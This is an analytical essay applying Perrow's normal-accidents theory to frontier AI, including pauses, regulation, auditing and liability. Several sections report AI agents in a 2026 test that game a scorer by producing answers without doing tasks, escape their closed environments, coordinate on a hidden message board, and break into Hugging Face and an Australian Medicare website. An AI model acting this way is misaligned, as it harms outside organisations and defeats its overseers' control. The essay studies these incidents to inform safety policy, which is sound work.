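Perrow died in 2019 and never placed AI on his chart, so any verdict on it is an inference from his method. Frontier AI covers activities that differ in how much harm they could do and how hard they would be to replace, so no single verdict fits them all. His method supports tolerating most narrow AI tools, restricting AI systems that act on the internet by themselves, and abandoning, at least for now, AI research that runs without human control. The verdict on training the most capable models depends on how much harm those models could do, which experts dispute. A pause is not one of Perrow's three verdicts (tolerate, restrict or abandon), but it can be a temporary restriction or a ban that ends once developers meet certain conditions.

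### Earlier applications to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, written before today's chatbots existed, argued that many AI systems had both of the properties Perrow warned about. Nobody understood the inside of a neural network well enough to predict everything it would do, and programs that traded shares or defended computer networks acted faster than a person could step in. He thought many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. Operators might also fail to recognise a near miss because the systems were so opaque.

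Maas made an exception for uses in which people slow the process down. A program that advises courts on sentencing can be badly biased, but a court must act on its advice, which leaves time for someone to notice the error. He worried most about competition, especially in war, where each side gains by acting faster. A human supervisor may not help much in those cases, because people get used to approving whatever the machine proposes. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile crews relied on a faulty identification system and shot down friendly aircraft.

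His remedies were all restrictions or improvements. He suggested making systems slower or easier to understand, limiting what they could do outside their intended settings, and varying their designs so that one fault would not affect them all. He reasoned that people can configure AI in more ways than a nuclear plant, which leaves more room for redesign. He called these ideas "largely speculative". He did not estimate what society would lose by doing without AI, so he applied Perrow's theory of accidents but not the policy chart.

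*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combined the ideas of both schools into a guide for assessing an AI system before it fails. Williams and Yampolskiy expected normal accidents to become more common as AI took on broader roles, because operators would understand less of the whole system. They found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. The database is not a representative sample, but it suggests that accidents deserve at least as much attention as malicious acts. They also warned that software meant to explain a model's behaviour can add to the confusion when it fails, as two conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island.

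Both papers mostly treated AI as part of something else, such as a weapon or a market. In July 2026, an accident at an AI company gave much more direct evidence about large numbers of AI systems working with little supervision.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied private data and code.

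The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had not given these agents a way to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and found that they could leave notes for one another there. Perrow was interested in this kind of unplanned connection. One of his examples in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* is a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked from the damaged tank into the pump room and then into the engine room, where it exploded. Nobody had designed the tank to affect the engine,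 but they were close together.

Other conditions also had to be present. Some of the tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent, so agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. The training had also sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, which made them more likely to do it again.

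Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and METR concludes that they did so mainly to learn more about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check. This fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity well, since the test's planners could hardly have predicted the attack from any one part of the test.

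The figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The main findings are more reliable than the exact counts because the investigators had the agents' own messages.

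The evidence on coupling is mixed. After running their first command on a Hugging Face machine, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI did not notice what the agents had done until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Yet OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time. Unlike a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown, an agent stops working when someone turns off the computer it runs on. The system was therefore fairly loosely coupled by Perrow's definition, but it was tightly coupled in practice because the agents finished the attack before anyone knew to stop them.

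### A normal accident or a preventable lapse?

OpenAI had received warnings for about two months, although it blames the agents' behaviour on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds like a normal accident. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the software store. By 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet, and at about that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were again using the store to communicate, and advised that the test did not need to stop.

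The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had gained control of it, so they took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

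The attack would probably not have happened if people had tried harder to prevent it. If OpenAI had kept the tests off after 5 July until it understood why the agents were communicating, those agents could not have attacked Hugging Face six days later. The incident resembles the hole at Davis-Besse, where workers kept replacing clogged filters without finding out what was clogging them.

OpenAI's staff responded in early July in a way that would have looked diligent for an ordinary computer fault. They changed passwords, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. These measures failed within a day because they didn't change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI later searched its old training records and found that this kind of cheating had been increasing during training. It might have understood the danger if it had studied those records in May, though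 it would have needed to know what to look for.

An essay on AIhub objects to explaining cascading failures as "autonomous behavior", because the phrase hides the people who chose the system's goals, permissions and limits. The objection applies here because people at OpenAI connected the agents to a shared store, removed safeguards and restarted the tests. There is less evidence that executives knowingly failed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July, but this is the company's own account, and METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings.

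The distinction between a normal accident and a lapse matters more for choosing a remedy than for Perrow's chart, which counts harm from both. A company can learn to act on warnings, but if accidents would happen anyway, the remedy is a different design or doing without the technology.

### Where AI falls on the chart

Ohio University's *Book Review* lists the features by which Perrow recognised interactive complexity, including unrelated parts that sit close together, many connections through a common part, unfamiliar feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding of the process. The Hugging Face incident had all of these. But complexity and coupling are not axes of Perrow's policy chart, and they affect his recommendation only by making accidents more likely. A complex, tightly coupled system that can do little harm therefore still belongs among the technologies to tolerate.

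The scores in the table are inferences, and someone with different views about AI could reasonably change several of them.

| Use of AI | Complexity | Coupling | Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tools | Medium | Loose | Low | Medium | Tolerate and improve |
| Supervised assistants | Medium | Loose | Low to medium | Medium | Tolerate and improve |
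| Agents with internet access | High | Tight in practice | Medium to high | Low to medium | Restrict |
| Frontier training runs | High | Loose if someone is watching | Disputed | Medium | Restrict, but see below |
| Fully automated AI research | Very high | Tight | Very high | Low | Abandon for now |

A narrow tool does one job, such as marking possible tumours on an X-ray. Its low catastrophic potential determines the verdict under Perrow's rule. Even if nobody understands how the program works, it can harm only the patients whose scans it reads, and a doctor can check those scans. The same kind of program would belong elsewhere on Perrow's chart if an army used it to choose targets.

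An assistant answers questions or drafts work for a person who reads the result before acting on it. That person provides the slack, as the court does in Maas's example. The score would rise if people stopped checking, or if one model served so many people that a single fault could mislead them all at once (a common-mode failure). Perrow scored only accidents, not deliberate misuse. Someone who expects assistants to help criminals make weapons would restrict the answers they can give about weapons, even though assistants score low enough on Perrow's chart to be tolerated.

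The verdict on agents depends mostly on the cost of alternatives. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths, but agents with the same abilities could do far more harm if they broke into a hospital or a power company. Society can get much of the benefit of agents without accepting all of this risk, because an agent can ask for permission before consequential actions or work without internet access. OpenAI's later experiments support restricting agents rather than abandoning them. When the company gave its models the software and instructions that its ordinary customers receive, their tendency to break into other systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and calls some of them preliminary, but a difference that large suggests that an agent's danger depends heavily on how people set it up.

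Training runs are harder to classify. A company can usually stop a run and continue later from a saved copy, so the coupling is loose as long as somebody is paying attention. A training run can still cause an accident itself, since OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May, during training. The larger risk comes from what the finished model could do. If the worst plausible accident is a serious computer break-in, Perrow's method would put training among the technologies to tolerate and improve. If the worst plausible accident could kill millions of people, training would belong near nuclear power, and the verdict would depend on what society would lose by stopping.

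People who agree about how complex AI is can still reach opposite verdicts on a halt if they imagine worst accidents of different sizes. Suppose that stopping frontier training for a year would cost society $500 billion in delayed benefits, which equals 62,500 lives at $8 million per life, the value implied by the German nuclear study. If the worst accident would kill 10,000 people, the halt would cost too much even if it were certain to prevent the accident. A halt that reduced the chance of an accident killing 10 million people by about 0.6 percentage points would be worthwhile. Nobody knows the right figures, and Perrow would have disliked the method.

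In fully automated AI research, AI systems would design and train their successors with hardly any human involvement. The complexity is very high because a fault in one model could pass into the next, and the people trying to find it might depend on models that share it. Coupling would also get tighter as the humans who slow the work down leave the process. Human researchers could instead direct the work and use AI to help them, which would be slower but would still produce most of the same discoveries eventually. Perrow put nuclear power in his "abandon" category because it had very high potential for catastrophe and giving it up would sacrifice fairly little, and the same reasoning would apply here. But if full automation would bring cures for major diseases many years sooner, people would die waiting under the slower approach, and restriction would be easier to defend than abandonment.

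These scores can go out of date quickly. Perrow underestimated the danger of chemical plants a few months before Bhopal, although the industry had existed for generations. OpenAI's routine hacking test became much more dangerous when the company ran it with a more persistent model. A regulator who used the chart for AI would need to rescore each activity whenever the models improved.

### What companies have paused

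OpenAI first stopped the hacking test, and on 20 July it blocked the test from running at all. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, although on 29 July it found one more version still running. It stopped training the main model and others derived from it, and moved them to restricted storage. OpenAI could still study the models there or use them again, so this was closer to restriction than to abandonment.

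OpenAI then paused its work more widely. In August it suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

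The company also gave up its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a model from customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI's own tests. A model that the company never intended to release did most of the damage, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

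Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had similar accidents in its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Six months earlier, in the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it had dropped a much broader commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

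The new condition allows a pause when a company has a large enough lead to stop without losing its place. It rules out a pause when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to skip safety precautions. But Anthropic's pause in the summer shows that a company can stop particular dangerous work without a general promise to do so. The loss of the pledge matters more for halts that would make a company lose its market position.

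### Calls to stop or slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer announced such a pause.

The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) went further. It called for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do this safely and under control, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. In Perrow's terms, they wanted to abandon this technology, but with conditions for resuming its development. They did not ask anyone to give up existing assistants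 or narrow tools, so their proposal is compatible with the chart, which tolerates those uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed milder measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to the news agency ANI, he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Coordinating on speed would slow development more, but a company cannot do it alone.

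| Action or proposal | What it would stop | Nearest verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026 | Particular models, training runs and tests | Restrict |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One public release | Restrict |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Some tests and riskier training | Restrict |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Nothing, since it removes a promise to stop | A move from restriction towards toleration |
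| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All work on building superintelligence, until conditions are met | Abandon, with a way back |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | No particular project, but the pace would slow | Restrict |

### Would rivals simply carry on?

The most common objection to a pause is that other developers would continue. When investors feared losing genetic engineering to Japan, Perrow replied that the public would get the same products anyway. For AI, that reply addresses the worry about losing the benefits but not the dangers, because another company could cause the same accident.

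Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99^5). If one developer stops, it falls to about 3.9 per cent. But if the other four hurry to take advantage and their risk rises to 1.25 per cent each, the total returns to about 4.9 per cent. If the developer's example instead persuades the others to be more careful, the total could fall well below 3.9 per cent.

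This makes the objection a strong argument against one company giving up frontier training altogether. Unlike the biologists who paused their DNA experiments in 1974, AI companies depend on investors and customers who can go elsewhere. The objection is a much weaker argument against stopping a dangerous test. If OpenAI had left its tests switched off in July, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing. So a company should not cite its rivals' behaviour as a reason to continue work that is likely to harm other people directly.

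### What would people lose?

A pause also delays any benefits of the next models, and the size of the loss depends on what stops. If a government halted only new training, people could keep their existing tools and would miss only the improvements. Switching off existing systems would be a far greater loss, because businesses and hospitals have begun to depend on them. The gap between these losses will grow over time, so a technology that was easy to give up by the criteria in Perrow's 1984 book can become hard to give up within a few years.

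Much of what AI companies would lose in a short pause is their position relative to one another, which hardly counts by Perrow's standard because it matters little to anyone else. A long delay to medical research would count for more, because sick people could die in the meantime. A pause could also do harm through what people use instead. Germany's exit from nuclear power was much more harmful because coal replaced some of the lost electricity, and a halt by the more careful AI developers could similarly leave the public using models from less careful ones. Supporters of a pause need to say what people would use during it and who would make it.

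### Could a pause teach anybody anything?

In *Beyond Body Counts*, a critical review of Perrow's book, the Harvard policy scholar Steven Kelman asked how far continued work with nuclear power or genetic engineering would make interactions within these systems less unexpected. If people learn about a technology mainly by running it, a pause could leave them as ignorant as before.

Some failures appear only in use. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault in the adaptive control systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted themselves to the machinery they controlled. During long steady periods, these systems received too little information to keep their settings accurate. After working well for a long time, they would suddenly oscillate and then settle down again. Designers could not predict this because it happened only when a controller was running real machinery, so a pause spent on theory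 would not have revealed the problem.

But OpenAI learned a great deal without training another model. After the attack it reviewed millions of past training and test runs and found that agents had increasingly been cheating, probing their surroundings and sharing information they should not have shared. A company rushing to build its next model has little reason to spend weeks studying how the last one misbehaved, and a pause gives its staff time to do so.

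The time required need not be very long. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would want to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would reliably remove the cause. OpenAI's two-day interruption in early July was long enough to repair the software store but not to answer these questions.

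Waiting for better evidence is also risky. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. There has since been another warning, when OpenAI's agents got past a different restriction in September. The investigator's worry is still reasonable, because a more capable model might do much more damage the first time it escaped, or might hide its behaviour better.

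A company is most likely to learn from a pause if it decides beforehand which questions it must answer before restarting. A good condition would require it to explain why agents had broken the rules, change the training or the setup accordingly, and then show in a small, closely watched test that the behaviour had become rare. Limited tests of this kind helped to justify relaxing the DNA rules in the 1970s. Pausing "until we are confident" is a worse condition, because commercial pressure can make a company confident too soon.

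## What would splitting up hazards and holding executives to account mean for AI?

Perrow proposed splitting up the hazards that society keeps and making executives answer for harm they knowingly allow. He did not apply either remedy to frontier AI, so applying them here is an inference. Splitting up works fairly well for the systems an AI agent can reach and for the services that depend on one model, but badly for the model itself, because a copy of a dangerous model is as dangerous as the original.

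### What is concentrated?

Only a few companies can afford the chips needed to train a frontier model, and even checking such models is expensive. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had its models search about 50 petabytes of data for other cases of misbehaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search used around 7,000 AI chips (GPUs) and cost more than $500,000 a day, a rate of over $180 million a year. A small developer could not afford to check its agents this thoroughly, which is one argument for having few developers.

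Users are concentrated too, since many businesses use the same company's models. In December 2024 OpenAI installed new monitoring software that disabled the control system in most of its large computer clusters. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, the company identified the problem within minutes, but ChatGPT users and businesses relying on its products still lost service for hours. This was a common-mode failure, though a mild and obvious one. If a widely used model kept running but began giving subtly wrong answers, its users might take much longer to notice.

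A business can limit this danger by keeping a second supplier or a way to work without AI. The backup costs money and may be worse at the job, but it prevents one company's bad update from stopping everyone at once.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the agent examined source code and opened internal files. But the website held only aggregate statistics, and the government kept individual claims and personal information in separate systems. OpenAI's review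 found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

In Perrow's terms, the statistics were in their own module. That separation limited the harm, even though the agency probably wasn't thinking about AI agents when it built the website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor.

AI companies can also divide the hazard by limiting what each agent can do. An agent that looks up statistics needs to read web pages, but not to run commands on other people's computers. A company can filter what the agent sends, give it passwords that expire after one task, and require a person's approval before it does anything besides read web pages. Cutting an agent's access from ten equally valuable systems to one reduces the damage it can do by misbehaving to about a tenth.

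These limits make agents less useful, and they work only if the agents cannot bypass them. OpenAI's agents repeatedly found ways out of closed tests. A limit enforced on the agent's own computer is therefore weaker than one enforced on a separate machine that the agent cannot change.

### Copies share their flaws

Replacing one agent that can reach ten systems with ten agents that can each reach one may achieve little if all ten run the same model. They have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so a situation that makes one misbehave will often make the others misbehave too. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined the same attack.

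Using models from different companies helps, but less than it might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that uses one company's model to check another's should therefore expect the checker to miss some errors because it would make them too.

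Models also depend on ordinary software that may contain a common flaw. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australian officials took down and urgently repaired several government websites in October 2026, after researchers had used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, AI is tightening the coupling between systems that share software, because their owners have much less time to repair them.

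### Open release or a few closely watched developers?

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. This ends a single company's control over the model, but it doesn't deconcentrate the hazard, because every holder has the whole model. It is like the owner of the 90-ton chlorine tank giving nine neighbours a 90-ton tank each.

Suppose a developer that keeps a dangerous model to itself has a 1 per cent chance each year of letting it cause a disaster. If it publishes the weights and 200 organisations run the model, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999^200). The worst possible disaster is as large as before. In July, OpenAI was able to move its misbehaving models into restricted storage, but a developer cannot take back copies on thousands of other people's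 computers. People who have the weights can also train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The case for open release is still strong for many models. Outside researchers can study published weights without the developer's permission, whereas METR's investigators had six days and saw only what OpenAI let them see. A hospital that runs its own copy does not lose service when a supplier has an outage or raises its prices. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to dominate the economy and the government, which was one of Perrow's main concerns.

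Those who favor a few closely watched developers reply that inspectors can visit five companies but not five thousand users, and that a company can withdraw a model or cut off a customer who misuses it. These safeguards work only if someone is actually watching. OpenAI had complete control of its agents in the summer of 2026 but took weeks to notice some of what they had done.

Perrow wanted to break up both hazardous stocks and powerful firms, and for AI these aims can conflict. A water plant that stops using chlorine gas reduces its hazardous stock without making anyone more powerful. Publishing an AI model's weights spreads power, but it does so by copying the hazard.

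A government could treat the two problems separately, using competition law against dominant AI companies and allowing open release of models whose worst plausible misuse or accident would be tolerable. For the most dangerous models, the number of organisations holding the weights matters more than the variety of owners, so on Perrow's reasoning the weights should stay with a few organisations that inspectors can reach. It is hard to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict, and the decision has to come before release. Australia plans to make assessment of open models compulsory, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the proposed rules.

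### How Australia learned of the break-in

The agent broke into the Medicare website early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, after trying to get non-public data from another agency. Nobody at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later.

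It did so by email, at 2.42 am, to an address where the public can report security problems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister released in November. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email.

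The weakness had therefore stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, and OpenAI had a record of it for the last 34. Anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia was responsible for the final five days, and for a website that an agent could break into without a password. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese told reporters investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

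OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which concedes that the company "should have handled our response better". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the response had not been good enough. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations, but had since learned that it was better to tell them early with partial information. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

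### Error or executive failure?

Perrow's term "executive failure" covers only harm that follows from top managers' knowing choices. On the public evidence, the break-in looks like an ordinary organisational failure rather than an executive one. Agents in OpenAI's closed tests had begun reaching the internet without permission in May, so the company had reason to be careful, but nothing published shows that an executive expected an agent to attack a government website and let it run anyway.

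The delay is harder to excuse, because somebody at OpenAI chose to wait. A company searching billions of runs will get some false alarms, so it is reasonable to check the facts first. But Services Australia did not need a full account to take its website offline, and OpenAI still did not have one after four weeks of checking. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of the month, according to Anews, the company was saying that it had.

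On 5 September, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its agents had taken over wiki sites to use as message boards, and it called for more transparency about such incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It waited another five days to tell Australia about the Medicare website. HeadTopics adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the notice arrived.

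That meeting matters only if Altman knew about the break-in at the time, and the public record does not show whether he did. The released emails come from the Australian government, so they contain much about officials' decisions and little about OpenAI's. To establish executive failure, investigators would need company messages showing that senior managers had read the security team's record in August, that staff had recommended telling Australia sooner, and that someone had overruled them for commercial or political reasons. If the record instead sat in a queue with a hundred others, the delay was an organisational failure, and a better procedure might fix it.

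An earlier case had given OpenAI reason to take such decisions seriously. In June 2025 employees flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Canada. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it, though the company banned the account. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman later apologised to the town. In the Canadian case staff had to judge how dangerous a customer was, whereas in Australia the company already knew what its own agent had done. The Canadian case is evidence that OpenAI should have had a clear rule about when to warn outsiders, but not that its executives hid the Medicare incident.

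### Who could have forced OpenAI to report it?

Probably nobody would have been held to account under the rules in force that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian inquiry that notification was voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It was unclear whether the break-in violated any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

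In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that lack proper security, refuse independent tests of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

Some American and European rules already require part of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. With a similar deadline in Australia, the Medicare notice would have come 26 days earlier. But the California and New York laws mainly address catastrophic risks and require developers to report to state officials, so they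 might not cover an attack on a foreign statistics website. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

| Instrument | Main requirement | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside the company |
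| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders who work inside the company | Nobody, unless a contract or law provides for it |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports and protection for some staff | The state's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | The state's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
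| Australia's planned law | Security controls, independent tests and rapid notice | A new regulator, if parliament agrees |
| Negligence lawsuits | Reasonable care | People who suffer harm, through the courts |

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has also opened an inquiry into AI companies. It can act against a company that deceives the public, for example by advertising safeguards it does not use. But the commission is not a safety inspectorate and cannot set technical standards for training runs.

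A duty to report incidents must not punish companies for reporting them. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in if OpenAI had not reported it. A large automatic fine for every reported incident would give companies a reason not to search their old records. Under Australia's plans, companies that report on time should get some protection from penalties. American pilots similarly receive immunity when they report their own mistakes.

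### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks this again. A committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure managers fix the problems.

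The board committee is the part closest to Perrow's concern with executives, since directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later. But he also observed that boards tend to appoint people like themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "self-policing". None of the four layers requires a company to tell the victims when its models break into their systems. If the accord had been in force in August, OpenAI could have followed all of it and still waited until September to tell the victims.

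The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to develop the standards themselves. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assurance asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm would gain from stricter accreditation, but the question is good. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. An auditor that stands to lose that much income has a strong reason to accept its client's explanations.

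*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to AI companies and wait before taking jobs in the industry. It also proposes standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Congress created such a body for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they too have an interest in more audits.

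They also define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors get more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the Medicare website were running in OpenAI's own tests. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say nobody can yet do such an audit. They also warn that findings can go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with audits, and the same limits would apply to any audit a state required.

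Outside evaluators who work inside a company all year could notice changes that a yearly audit would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in, but a company can end access it has only promised when the findings become embarrassing. The NRC keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, but having one at Davis-Besse did not prevent the hole in its reactor lid. Evaluators may also grow close to the people they work with, as Perrow suspected the Berkeley researchers had. They would be more useful if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could report a danger to a regulator without the company's approval.

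### Staff who warn

Employees may know about a problem months before any auditor. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. The law would help an engineer who thought a model could contribute to mass deaths, but it probably would not have protected someone who contacted the Australian government in August about a statistics website, because that danger was nowhere near catastrophic.

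Near misses often look minor. If a law protects only warnings of catastrophe, employees have to predict how serious a problem will become, and Perrow thought people could usually tell only in hindsight. Protecting any good-faith report of unauthorised access by an AI agent would remove the need for that prediction, though companies would have to deal with more false alarms.

### Making companies pay for the harm

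Through lawsuits, courts can hold a company responsible even where no regulator exists. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards can already have legal force in American courts, because a company that ignores them may find it hard to show it took reasonable care. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 a court held the owner of a tugboat responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court might find an AI company negligent for leaving out a cheap network filter, even if its competitors had left it out too.

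Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a $5 billion safeguard would remove a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Society should want the safeguard, since it prevents an expected loss of $10 billion. But a company that could pay at most $100 billion in damages would expect to save only $1 billion, so taking the risk would be cheaper.

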